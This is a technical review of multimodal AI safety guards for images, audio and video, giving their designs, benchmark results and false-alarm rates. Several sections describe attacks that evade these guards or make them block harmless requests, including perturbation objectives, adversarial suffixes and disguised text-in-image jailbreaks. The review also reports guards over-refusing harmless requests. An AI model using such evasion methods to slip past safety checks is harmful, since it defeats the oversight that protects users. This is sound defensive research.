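Llama Guard 3 Vision returns its label immediately, whereas the guard in *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) first writes out its reasoning. The aim is to handle difficult cases better and give moderators an explanation they can check. Its developers built a training set of 123,000 samples with 631,000 reasoning steps, covering text, images and both together. They first trained the guard to imitate these examples, then joined samples together to make harder ones and continued with reinforcement learning.

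GuardReasoner-VL clearly outperforms Llama Guard 4. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 0.76 on image prompts and 0.63 on answers. It's hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning, since the two guards also differ in training data and base model. GuardReasoner-VL did no better than the general model Qwen3-VL-8B on the eight sets of images with text, although it was well ahead on images alone.

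Singh and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by turning it on and off in one guard, Nemotron 3.5. They supplied written policies for nine settings and measured F1 for each. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for a game company's policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film company's. On a general safety policy, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The overall average was 0.85 in both modes, so reasoning provided explanations but made this guard slower without improving its overall accuracy. These tests used text policies and requests, so reasoning might still help more when the danger depends on the combination of an image and a question.

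SingGuard is designed to limit computation by reasoning only when needed. Its fast mode gives a label and a category. Its slow mode describes the content, checks each rule in turn and then gives a final verdict. The hybrid mode starts with the label alone and stops if the label's normalized probability is high enough. Otherwise it continues with the full check.

This saves time on clear cases, but the slower reasoning step never checks confident mistakes, so an attacker can avoid it by getting a confident "safe" from the first step.

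Even when the guard does reason, its first label can influence what follows. The Ant Group team found that after ordinary training, the reasoning could simply justify the label the guard had already written. They therefore excluded the first word from the reinforcement-learning update and rewarded the final answer:

$$R=0.8\,R_{\text{binary}}+0.2\,R_{\text{category}}$$

The first term rewards a correct choice between safe and unsafe, and the second rewards naming the right rule. The guard can therefore get the full reward when its reasoning corrects a wrong first label.

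### Policies supplied at run time

A bank, a school and a medical service need different rules, and an operator may want to change them without retraining the guard. SingGuard accepts rules in ordinary language, including exceptions. The operator can also replace or extend its default list of more than 80 kinds of risk.

The main difficulty is making the guard follow the new rules instead of the ones it learned. SingGuard trains the guard on the same content under different policies and recalculates the correct label each time. An unsafe item becomes safe if the rule it broke is removed or an exemption is added, and a safe item becomes unsafe if a rule is widened to include it. This fills the gap in Llama Guard 3 Vision's training. In the medicine label example, an operator could forbid personal treatment advice but allow the assistant to read out printed instructions.

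The training helped, but not enough to make custom rules dependable. When policies changed at run time, SingGuard's slow mode was right 74.15% of the time, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The developers ran these tests themselves and used language models to generate many of the training and test rules, so an operator's hand-written policy could be easier or harder to follow. Anyone who relies on an exception should test it with examples it should cover and similar ones it shouldn't.

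### Smaller and faster guards

A guard runs on every request, so its size and speed matter more than those of a defense that runs occasionally. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 has 4 billion parameters, about a third as many as Llama Guard 4. Singh and colleagues built it on Google's Gemma 3 and trained it in 12 languages. It can judge a prompt, an image and an answer together, but it accepts only one image.

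In the hand-labelled part of the training data, 99% of the images were real photographs or text on a plain background. Earlier datasets such as VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench rely heavily on synthetic pictures, which may teach a guard to recognize features that users' photos don't have.

| Test | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 | Gemma 3-4B, before guard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, F1 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
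| MM-SafetyBench, F1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Harmless images flagged | 3.0% | 2.6% | – |
| Time to complete verdict | 76 ms | 118 ms | – |

Even without guard training, Gemma 3-4B beat Llama Guard 4 on VLGuard and almost matched it on MM-SafetyBench, so some of Nemotron's advantage comes from starting with a better model. Comparing Nemotron with Gemma is a fairer way to measure what the training added, which was 0.15 on VLGuard and 0.11 on MM-SafetyBench.

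Adding the ability to read images reduced accuracy on text only slightly. Nemotron averaged 0.85 on text prompts, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3Guard, a text-only guard. On prompts from seven multilingual tests, the two scored almost the same.

The timings are for one request at a time on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, with reasoning turned off. A 76-millisecond delay would hardly be noticeable next to the several seconds a VLM can take to answer. Each check would take longer on a busy service, which would have to run many at once.

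Most of Nemotron's false alarms were on documents. Singh and colleagues suggest that forms and scanned pages resemble private information, which the policy protects. They had added harmless documents, charts and diagrams to the training data to reduce this problem. A medicine label with a patient's name could plausibly trigger the same mistake, so the 3.0% average may understate the risk of false alarms for a service that mainly reads documents.

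Qi and colleagues went further in reducing size. VLMShield doesn't use a language model to reach its verdict. It takes features from CLIP and passes them to a network with only about 2 million weights. CLIP can read at most 77 tokens, or word pieces, at once, so VLMShield splits a longer prompt into n overlapping chunks. It turns each chunk into a vector eᵢ and combines them:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(e_i,e_j),\qquad E_{\text{text}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

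A chunk gets more weight if it resembles the rest of the prompt. VLMShield then joins the text vector to the image vector, and the small network classifies the result. The weighting favours the main topic, which is usually what the guard needs. But a single harmful sentence in a long, harmless document would get less weight because it doesn't resemble the text around it.

VLMShield's published error rates are low. It missed none of the FigStep attacks, 2.13% of HADES attacks and 1.62% of the harmful requests in VLSafe, though it was not trained on any of these sets. It blocked 3.67% of the harmless questions in MM-Vet and 0.16% of those in MMBench. The check took 0.34 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for LLaVA-1.5-13B to generate an answer. Nemotron took only 0.076 seconds, even though VLMShield's classifier is much smaller, but the two groups ran separate tests, so the difference may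 come from their hardware or software.

VLMShield may not recognize harm as well as these figures suggest. Its harmless training examples came from two collections of image captions, and its harmful ones came from a jailbreak dataset. A network could separate the two by style or subject without learning much about harm. Qi and colleagues respond that different datasets of the same kind of attack form neighbouring groups in the feature space, which is some evidence that the features capture more than the source of the data.

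VLMShield wrongly blocked a question about the next step in a diagram for repairing a tyre and another about the second step in a workflow. Adding a little context, such as the fact that the question was about car maintenance, corrected 94.5% of its mistakes on MM-Vet. Like the blocked questions, FigStep attacks show the model a list of steps and ask about it. The detector may have learned to associate this format with attacks, which would explain both its perfect score on FigStep and these false alarms. A fair test of this explanation would use harmless instructions laid out exactly like FigStep's.

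### Checking the answer from inside the model

Guards that screen inputs block some requests that the protected model would have refused or answered safely. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) proposes OutGuard, which tries to step in only when the answer itself is harmful. It reads the model's hidden states, the internal vectors for each word of the answer. Its training data labels ordinary answers, refusals and replies that warn the user as safe, and only answers that provide harmful help as unsafe.

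OutGuard trains a classifier for each layer of the model. Often only a few words make an answer harmful, so each classifier learns which words to weight most before it classifies the whole answer. OutGuard keeps the classifiers that do best on held-out data and takes their majority vote. With LLaVA 1.6, it kept the classifiers for 18 layers, which added 1.37 GB of memory. The decision took 0.208 seconds on average.

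Li and Zhan say the check finishes before the answer is complete, but their formula uses the hidden states of every word in the answer. With that formula, the service would have to generate the whole answer and withhold it until the vote. OutGuard also needs access to the model's internals, so operators who reach a model through an API can't use it.

The table shows results for LLaVA 1.6 on the main test set. LoD is an earlier detector that also reads hidden states but learns to classify inputs. Li and Zhan retrained it on OutGuard's data and labels.

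| Guard | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| LoD, original | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| LoD, retrained on answer labels | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Most of the reduction in false alarms came from retraining LoD with the new data and labels, not from OutGuard's more elaborate classifier. This supports the central idea that a guard should judge answers, and suggests that a simpler version could provide much of the benefit. However, the retrained LoD missed far more harmful answers than the original.

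OutGuard was less accurate on unfamiliar data. On questions from MM-Vet and MM-SafetyBench, it blocked 20.8% of LLaVA's safe answers and 25.6% of Qwen3.5's. The researchers also added generated images to XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On this set, OutGuard's over-refusal rate was 58.4% with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen3.5, while the other guards' rates were 70.8% or higher. The training set had only 2,000 examples, and Li and Zhan suggest that broader data would help.

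A conventional guard that reads the finished answer needs no access to hidden states, and it can protect several models. Li and Zhan's comparison included only one such guard, ProGuard, so it doesn't show whether reading hidden states works better than reading the answer with a strong guard such as Nemotron or SingGuard.

### Screening in deployed assistants

The results above are for guards that researchers tested directly. They may not hold for commercial assistants, whose providers may use a different classifier, policy and threshold. The *Door-in-the-Face* experiments found a separate classifier in front of Claude Opus 5, but they used text prompts, so they didn't measure how often the service blocks harmless images or misses harmful ones.

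An outsider judging how well a deployed assistant screens images would need to know how often the guard misses attacks and raises false alarms at the threshold the provider uses, with separate figures for uploaded images, text answers and generated pictures.

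## Guard models for audio, video and mixed input

A service can screen a spoken request by transcribing it and passing the text to a text guard. This works when all the harm is in the words. But a recording can also be unsafe because of who is speaking or what is happening in the background, and a transcript leaves both out.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a user asks a voice generator for a clip with this transcript: "I have decided to withdraw from the race. Thank you all for your support." The transcript contains nothing that a text guard would block. But the clip could mislead thousands of voters if it uses a candidate's cloned voice and appears the day before an election.

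*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists audio risks drawn from the published policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. Some clips contain harmful sounds, such as gunfire or screams, but no speech. Others imitate a public figure. Others are dangerous because of a combination of features, such as sexual content in a child's voice. Transcription discards tone, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this hides hostility and urgency.

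### AudioGuard

AudioGuard checks the sound and the words separately, then combines the results:

1. SoundGuard, a small classifier, scores the recording from 0 to 1 on each of its sound labels. These cover more than 6,000 public figures, children's voices, and sounds such as gunfire, crashes and forced entry.
2. The speech recognition model Whisper transcribes the recording, and TextGuard, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, scores the transcript for 15 kinds of harmful content.
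3. A list of rules turns the scores into a decision to allow the clip, block it or send it for review.

Rule r applies when every score it mentions reaches its threshold:

$$\phi_r(s,c)=\Big(\bigwedge_{k\in S_r}s_k\ge\tau_k\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigwedge_{\ell\in C_r}c_\ell\ge\tau_\ell\Big)$$

Here s holds the sound scores and c the content scores, and S_r and C_r are the labels the rule uses. τ is the threshold for each label, and ∧ means "and". Suppose a rule blocks misinformation in a public figure's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A clip that scores 0.9 for the voice and 0.7 for misinformation triggers the rule, but one that scores 0.9 and 0.2 does not.

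The withdrawal announcement would probably get the second pair of scores, because its words look harmless. An operator could write a rule based on the voice alone, but it would also block genuine recordings of the candidate, because SoundGuard's labels identify the speaker without indicating whether the voice is cloned.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with five audio-language models that they prompted to act as guards. They counted a prediction as correct only if both the sound label and the content label were right. For clips without speech, only the sound label had to be right. The table shows accuracy on three of the seven tests and the average over all seven.

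| Guard | Speech, including risky voices | Sounds without speech | Jailbreak-AudioBench | Average of seven tests | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5% | 59.7% | 43.0% | 49.9% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 37.9% | 82.9% | 52.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 60.7% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 1.8 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 82.9% | 67.2% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 86.2% | 74.0% | 3.2 |
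| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 1.4 |

The strict scoring explains most of AudioGuard's lead on speech. Gemini 3 classified the content correctly 93.4% of the time, almost the same as TextGuard's 93.6%, but usually got the speaker wrong. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the general models. They had to give the speaker's identity in a fixed format, which the researchers checked by exact text matching. The published prompt also doesn't mention gunfire or other sounds, while SoundGuard was built around the labels in the test.

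Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Under strict scoring, overall accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on either label alone. But on clips from tests of the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard's reported accuracy is 89.0% overall and 79.0% on sound alone. The size of its lead is therefore uncertain, although a 10-point error wouldn't remove the gap on speech.

The times are also hard to compare because Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor, while the times for GPT-Audio and Gemini 3 include sending the clip over the internet and waiting for a reply.

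Background noise lowered AudioGuard's accuracy on speech modestly, from 83.2% to 79.3%. Language had a larger effect. TextGuard, which was trained on English examples, had an F1 score of 0.86 in English but between 0.56 and 0.69 in the 16 other languages tested. Accuracy also depended on the thresholds. On the three tests that Kang and colleagues built themselves, it averaged 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, 82.3% at 0.3 and 35.8% at 0.1.

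### One model for every kind of input

GuardReasoner-Omni extends the approach of GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons in writing before giving a verdict, to video and audio. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 181,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning on cases it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The reward was

$$R=\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}\,(R_{\text{acc}}-R_{\text{length}})$$

The first factor is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. R_acc gives half a point each for correct verdicts on the request and the answer. R_length penalizes long reasoning only when both verdicts are right, so training doesn't reward the guard for cutting its reasoning short on cases it gets wrong. The length penalty reduced the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 with little change in accuracy.

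An image guard can screen a video by checking sample frames and flagging the video if it flags any of them. This ignores the order of events, so a guard might need to process the whole input. With 16 frames per video, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.19 on XD-Violence, a set of violent and ordinary videos, compared with 0.96 for the 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-Omni. However, GuardReasoner-Omni had trained on other videos from the same collection.

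Its average F1 on audio requests was 0.86, only slightly above the 0.84 of Qwen3-Omni, a general model with no guard training. The guard's F1 ranged from almost 1.00 on Jailbreak-AudioBench to 0.45 on MuTox, a collection of toxic and ordinary speech in many languages.

Neither paper tests the other's guard, and F1 is not comparable with AudioGuard's strict accuracy, so we can't say which design is more accurate on audio. Speed is also hard to compare. AudioGuard runs three models but can run the sound check in parallel with the other two. GuardReasoner-Omni is one model, but it has to write its reasoning for every request. Zhu and colleagues don't give a time in seconds, but at an assumed 100 tokens per second, 177 tokens would take about 1.8 seconds.

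AudioGuard is easier to inspect and adjust than GuardReasoner-Omni, because an operator can see which rule blocked a clip and change a threshold without retraining. GuardReasoner-Omni gives an explanation that a moderator can read, but written reasoning may only justify a verdict the model has already reached, as the SingGuard developers found with their own guard. But AudioGuard can act only on sounds in its list of labels, which doesn't include a threatening tone, and it can't judge a recording together with a picture.

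### Omni-UBench

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, built from 183,977 samples of text, images, audio and video. The researchers tested seven general models and eight guards, but not AudioGuard. The guards were two sizes of GuardReasoner-Omni, two sizes of OmniGuard (a similar reasoning guard), MultiGuard (a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal states), and three general models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

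The benchmark gives each model three scores out of 100:

- Safety measures how well the model detects harmful requests, both ordinary ones and jailbreaks.
- Utility is the share of harmless requests that it correctly passes.
- Reliability measures how rarely it raises two kinds of false alarm. In one test, the researchers paired harmless media with typed phrases common in jailbreaks, such as "Answer the question in the audio." In the other, they replaced the content with a blank image, a silent clip or filler text.

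The balanced score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. The table shows seven of the models. We calculated some of the balanced scores from the published component scores.

| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5, general | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
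| OmniGuard-7B | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned as a guard | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, general | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiGuard | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 59.7 |

The two best models were general-purpose. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni as a guard raised its safety score by almost 14 points but lowered its reliability score by 12, so its balanced score hardly changed.

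GuardReasoner-Omni's false alarms are a serious problem for a voice assistant. The 7-billion-parameter version flagged 37% of harmless voice questions and 47% of harmless questions about videos. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model it was built on, flagged 5% and 4%, so the guard training probably caused most of these errors. OmniGuard-7B started from the same model and flagged 2% and 5%, but it missed far more attacks.

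MultiGuard had the best score on jailbreaks, but it also flagged 84% of silent clips. Its high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes harm.

Several guards failed on requests that hide their meaning. The four GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard models caught almost none of the CipherChat attacks, which write harmful requests in Morse code and other ciphers. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them, but a model could do this by flagging any text that looks encoded. On SIUO, which pairs text and images that are harmless separately but harmful together, the 15 models caught an average of 39% of these pairs.

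Harmful videos without accompanying text were also hard to detect. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8% of them and OmniGuard-7B 26%. GuardReasoner-Omni's excellent result on XD-Violence evidently didn't carry over to these unfamiliar videos.

### Systems that generate audio and video

Some generators produce video with sound from any mix of text, images, audio and video. An operator can screen the request, the finished clip or both. AudioGuard is designed for either stage. It can check a voice sample before a service clones it, and generated speech before the user receives it.

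Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, tested guards with a benchmark of 11,024 harmful requests that combine two to four types of input. In some requests every input is harmful, in some only one is, and in others the harm appears only when the inputs are combined.

Four generators produced 32,592 clips from these requests, and three human experts judged whether each clip showed the intended harm. The attack success rate was 91.7% on LTX-2, 78.8% on daVinci-MagiHuman, 73.2% on MiniMax-H3 and 34.0% on Seedance2, a commercial service with its own safeguards. Two of the generators were tested on only part of the benchmark. Seedance2 returned no video for 3,804 requests, and it is unclear whether it blocked the request or the finished clip. Of the 7,220 videos it returned, the experts judged 52% harmful.

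Jiang and colleagues also developed PerceptGuard, a guard for all four types of input. It gives a risk score without writing out its reasoning, but can produce an explanation on request. During training, it scores the complete request and also scores parts of it separately. If the parts are harmless but the combination is harmful, training adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{composed}}=\max\{0,\;0.2+\max_i r_i-r_J\}$$

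where rᵢ is the risk score of part i and r_J is the score of the complete request. If a picture scores 0.10 and a recording scores 0.15, the penalty disappears only when the combination scores at least 0.35. That is still below the blocking threshold of 0.5, so PerceptGuard also needs ordinary training on whether the complete request is harmful. Other penalties discourage it from lowering the score when harmless material surrounds a harmful input, or raising it when everything is harmless.

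The next table shows the share of harmful requests that three guards detected and the share of 550 harmless requests that they flagged. Direct requests state their aim openly, jailbreaks disguise it, adversarial attacks use optimized text or altered sound, and split attacks spread a harmful event over several harmless-looking fragments.

| Guard | All harmful | Direct | Jailbreak | Adversarial | Split | Harmless flagged |
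|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 61.4% | 73.8% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 48.8% | 10.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | 71.5% | 85.9% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| PerceptGuard | 86.1% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 94.9% | 91.7% | 8.6% |

PerceptGuard did no better than GuardReasoner-Omni on direct requests, so its advantage comes from disguised ones. Part of that advantage may come from training on similar attacks. Jiang and colleagues kept the test requests and scenarios out of the training data, but they used several of the same attack methods to create the training and test data.

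Harmless material can also hide a harmful input. In one test, researchers kept the harmful input fixed and gradually added harmless ones. The share of harmful cases that GuardReasoner-Omni caught fell from 73% to 56%, and Qwen3-Omni's share fell from 79% to 60%. An operator could check each input separately as well as together, but this would take more computation and probably cause more false alarms.

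None of these results show how well a guard would screen the finished clips. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used three general AI models to judge the clips. The three models all agreed on only 62.3% of the clips, while the three experts all agreed on 96.3%. The models sometimes missed harm that depended on sound and picture together, and harmful text and symbols in the video.

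### Attacks adapted to these guards

The main tests of AudioGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni and PerceptGuard don't include attacks adapted to the guard. The jailbreaks in Omni-UBench come from existing collections, and those in Multi2AV-Safety use published methods. AdvWave, which alters the sound itself, was designed to attack audio-language models rather than these guards, so AudioGuard's 95.3% accuracy on it measures performance against a fixed attack.

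An adaptive attack on AudioGuard could exploit the way its rules combine scores. If a rule requires both a public figure's voice and misinformation, the attacker needs to push only one score below its threshold, which they could do by altering the recording to disrupt either the speaker score or Whisper's transcript. Whisper and the speaker model underlying SoundGuard are both public, so an attacker could develop the alteration on their own copies. Compressing the audio first might disrupt a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it, as JPEG compression does for images, but an attacker could account for compression when optimizing the perturbation.

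GuardReasoner-Omni's weights are public, so an attacker could use them to optimize a recording or video to pass the guard. A useful test would require the altered input to pass the guard and still produce a harmful answer from the protected model, since the alteration might also make the attack fail on that model.

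## Attacks that fool guard models in both directions

A guard that reads images is itself a neural network, so a perturbation can fool it just as it can fool the model it protects. An attacker can make the guard pass a harmful request or block a harmless one. Most research focuses on the first kind of error. Chi and colleagues mention the second only in a footnote, where they write that it "does not seem to be a useful goal".

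### One input for two models

Someone who wants a harmful answer has to get the same image and question past the guard and past the protected model's own refusals. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how to attack an image classifier and a detector of attacks together. Applied to a VLM and a guard, their method looks for a perturbation δ that does well on both:

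$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;(1-\sigma)\log p(y\mid x+\delta,q)+\sigma\log p_G(\text{safe}\mid x+\delta,q)$$

Here x is the image, q is the typed question and y is the harmful answer. The VLM gives this answer with probability p, the guard assigns probability p_G to the input being safe, and σ sets the relative weight of the two aims.

Fooling both the guard and the model with one perturbation is harder than fooling either alone when the two aims conflict. For example, a perturbation that gives a harmless picture the features of a bomb should also make a guard more likely to flag it. Even when the aims don't conflict, fewer perturbations will achieve both. If 30% of candidate perturbations fool the guard, 20% fool the model, and the two outcomes are independent, only 6% fool both.

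If the protected model would answer a harmful question anyway, the attacker only needs to fool the guard. An attacker can also use different parts of the input against different models, such as the image against one and the text against the other. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) combines separate techniques against a VLM's safety training, its system prompt and its content filters.

The best measurements of these attacks come from text-only tests. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) used one guard model to check inputs to Qwen3-14B and another to check its outputs. An existing jailbreak never succeeded against this setup on a set of especially dangerous requests. The researchers then developed an attack on each part in turn and combined these attacks. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 rewordings of each, and took 507 H100 GPU-hours to develop.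 Its parts interfered with each other, and without guards it did worse than the existing jailbreak.

### Making a guard miss harm

Chi and colleagues attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision with full access to its weights. They changed the pixels of the images in 100 harmful conversations and added an optimized string of text (a suffix) to 100 harmful conversations without images. The table shows how often the guard labelled harmful content safe.

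| Attack | Guard judges | Missed, no attack | Missed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, up to 8/255 | Prompt | 21% | 70% |
| Image, no limit | Prompt | 21% | 82% |
| Image, up to 8/255 | Answer | 6% | 22% |
| Image, no limit | Answer | 6% | 27% |
| Suffix on the prompt | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Suffix on the prompt | Answer | 16% | 30% |
| Suffix on the answer | Answer | 16% | 75% |

Small changes to the image got most harmful prompts past the guard, but attacks through the prompt or image were much less effective when the guard judged answers. Chi and colleagues explain that the guard then relies mainly on the answer's text, which the attacker doesn't write. The last row supports this explanation, because the guard was as easy to fool on answers as on prompts once the suffix was attached to the answer itself. The guard therefore does better on answers because the attacker has limited access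 to them.

To use the attack in the last row on a real service, an attacker would have to make the protected model include the suffix in its answer. This is difficult but possible, and McKenzie and colleagues did something similar with their text model.

The researchers regard their results as a reasonable upper bound on the guard's practical weakness because they optimized each attack using the exact harmful answer, which a real attacker may never see since the guard blocks it. But each attack ran for at most 100 steps, and a longer one might do better. The tests also checked only whether the guard was fooled, not whether the altered prompts would still have drawn a harmful answer from the model it protects.

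### A readable attack on Qwen3-VL

Guards can also miss harm in images that contain no optimized noise. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a readable attack that disguises a harmful request as text in images. They sent 750 such requests to three Qwen3-VL models, with either no guard or one of three guards screening the input. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

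| Protected model | No guard | OpenAI's moderation service | GuardReasoner-VL-3B | GuardReasoner-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.1% | 48.1% | 44.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.7% | 52.7% | 48.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 53.1% | 54.3% |

OpenAI's service blocked none of the inputs, so it had no effect. In the 4B test, the smaller GuardReasoner-VL blocked 6.7% of requests (50) and the larger one 14.9% (112). Of these, about 24 and 67 respectively would otherwise have produced harmful answers. Nearly half of all the requests produced harmful answers without a guard, so the smaller guard did about as well as blocking 50 requests at random.

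The larger guard's block rate fell from 14.9% in the 4B and 8B tests to 3.6% in the 30B test. An input guard's verdict doesn't depend on which model it protects, so the difference must come from the inputs or from how the tests were run. The attack involves some random choices, so the versions of the requests used in the 30B test may have been harder to detect. Operators can't count on a stable block rate from this guard on disguised requests.

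Chen and colleagues used a fixed attack, not one adapted to any of the guards.

### Making a guard block harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that attackers can cause false alarms in text guards. They assumed the attacker could alter the template that a user's software adds to each prompt. Adding a string of about 30 characters, which looked like nonsense rather than an obvious threat, made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests.

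*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) extended the idea to images. The attacker perturbs an ordinary photo and posts it online. When someone else downloads the photo and uploads it with a harmless request, the guard blocks the request.

The difficulty is that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. An earlier method optimizes the photo to get the label "unsafe" with a set of sample questions. Against Llama Guard 3 Vision, this worked 96.5% of the time with those questions but only 68.7% with new ones. Shi and colleagues also make the photo resemble unsafe images in the guard's own vision encoder f, by minimizing

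$$L=-\log p_G(\text{unsafe}\mid x+\delta,q)-\lambda\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,z_j)/\kappa}\Big)$$

The first term pushes the output toward the label "unsafe" on a sample question q. The second moves the photo's vector toward the vectors z₁ to z_N of N unsafe images, where λ sets the weight of this term and κ sets how strongly the nearest images dominate. A perturbation that copies only one unsafe image may pick up details unrelated to harm, so the attack uses many. The success rate rose from 38% with one unsafe image to 82% with 50.

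They tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other open guards on 100 photos from each of two collections. The new requests were ones a user might make about each photo, such as asking for an edit. The table shows the share of harmless requests blocked with photos from TextVQA.

| Guard | Sample questions, up to 16/255 | New requests, up to 8/255 | New requests, up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.9% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
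| LLaVA-Guard | 98.2% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 97.1% | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 95.3% | 70.4% | 75.6% |

The guards blocked at most 0.4% of requests with the original photos. This baseline is low by design, because the researchers replaced any request that triggered a guard when its photo was unperturbed. But the attack's effect is far too large for these replacements to explain.

The attacker can also choose which category of harm the guard model reports. When Shi and colleagues used only violent or only sexual images as targets, Llama Guard 3 Vision reported the chosen category about 80% of the time.

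The perturbed photos fooled guards they were not made for only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, which the researchers attribute to differences between vision encoders. An attacker therefore needs to know which guard a service runs and have a copy of it.

Simple image processing helped only a little. With perturbations of up to 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%. Gaussian blur lowered it to 67.0%, and averaging neighbouring pixels lowered it to 61.4%. The perturbations were not optimized to survive any of these steps.

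### Who would do this, and what it costs users

Shi and colleagues suggest that a competitor might want to make a rival service unreliable. Because the attacks transfer poorly between guards, the competitor's own service would keep working if it used a different one. Someone who doesn't want AI services to edit or analyse their photos could also perturb them before posting.

Scattering perturbed photos around the internet would probably do little damage to a large service. If one upload in 10,000 carried a perturbation that works 80% of the time, the attack would cause 8 false alarms in 100,000 requests. A guard that wrongly flags 3% of harmless images, as Nemotron 3.5 did in its developers' tests, would raise about 3,000 in the same number of requests without any attack. The attack is more worrying when it targets an image that many people use, such as a company's product photo or a standard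 form.

When a guard wrongly refuses a request because of a photo, the user sees nothing wrong with the photo, and rewording the question usually won't help. If the service counts violations, the user may also lose their account over a false report of sexual or violent content. Operators who receive many complaints may raise the guard's threshold or turn it off, which would let more real attacks through.

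Someone who downloads a picture of a medicine label from a website is vulnerable to this attack, but someone who photographs their own label, as in input C, is safe unless the attacker can alter the photo before the guard receives it.

### Making guards harder to fool

Chi and colleagues recommend adversarial training, in which the guard learns from attacks made against it, but they did not test it. The available evidence comes from small image classifiers. Metzen and colleagues trained their detector at every step on new attacks against both the classifier and the detector, with the balance between the two targets set at random. They report that this counteracted the attack.

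Later results were less encouraging. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) broke ten detectors by designing an attack for each. In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), a detector trained on one kind of attack caught 62.7% of those attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only 1.7% when the attacker also optimized against that detector. Even after repeatedly retraining a detector against adaptive attacks, the researchers concluded that attackers could always find images that evade both it and the classifier.

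Adversarial training could also make it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms. A guard that learns to treat every perturbation as a sign of harm will block perturbed photos of pets and landscapes. To prevent this, the training data would need to include perturbed harmless images labelled safe.

Keeping the guard private should help, since Shi and colleagues needed the weights and their images transferred poorly. But a private guard may share weaknesses with a related public model. The strings that Zhang and colleagues made for Llama Guard 3 worked 65.8% of the time on Llama Guard 2, though only 0.7% of the time on GPT-4o. An attacker can also search for strings by querying the guard, without using its weights. Zhang and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 block between 51% and 87% of harmless requests this way, depending on where they inserted the string.

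McKenzie and colleagues advise operators not to release close relatives of their guards, and to make refusals look the same whether they come from the guard or the model. Their attack succeeded 71% of the time when it could tell whether the guard or the model had refused, and 33% when they developed it on different guards. These results fit the advice but don't test it directly. Identical refusals would also make it harder for honest users to work out that a faulty guard had blocked them.

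An operator could also randomize the guard's input or the choice of guard. Zhang and colleagues tried randomly altering the input, which weakened their attack but made the guard unreliable. With one kind of alteration, it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. Choosing a guard at random for each request might work better. With the four guards that Shi and colleagues tested, a photo made for one of them would cause a false alarm a little over 20% of the time instead of about 80%. They did not test random selection, or an attacker who optimizes one photo against all four guards.

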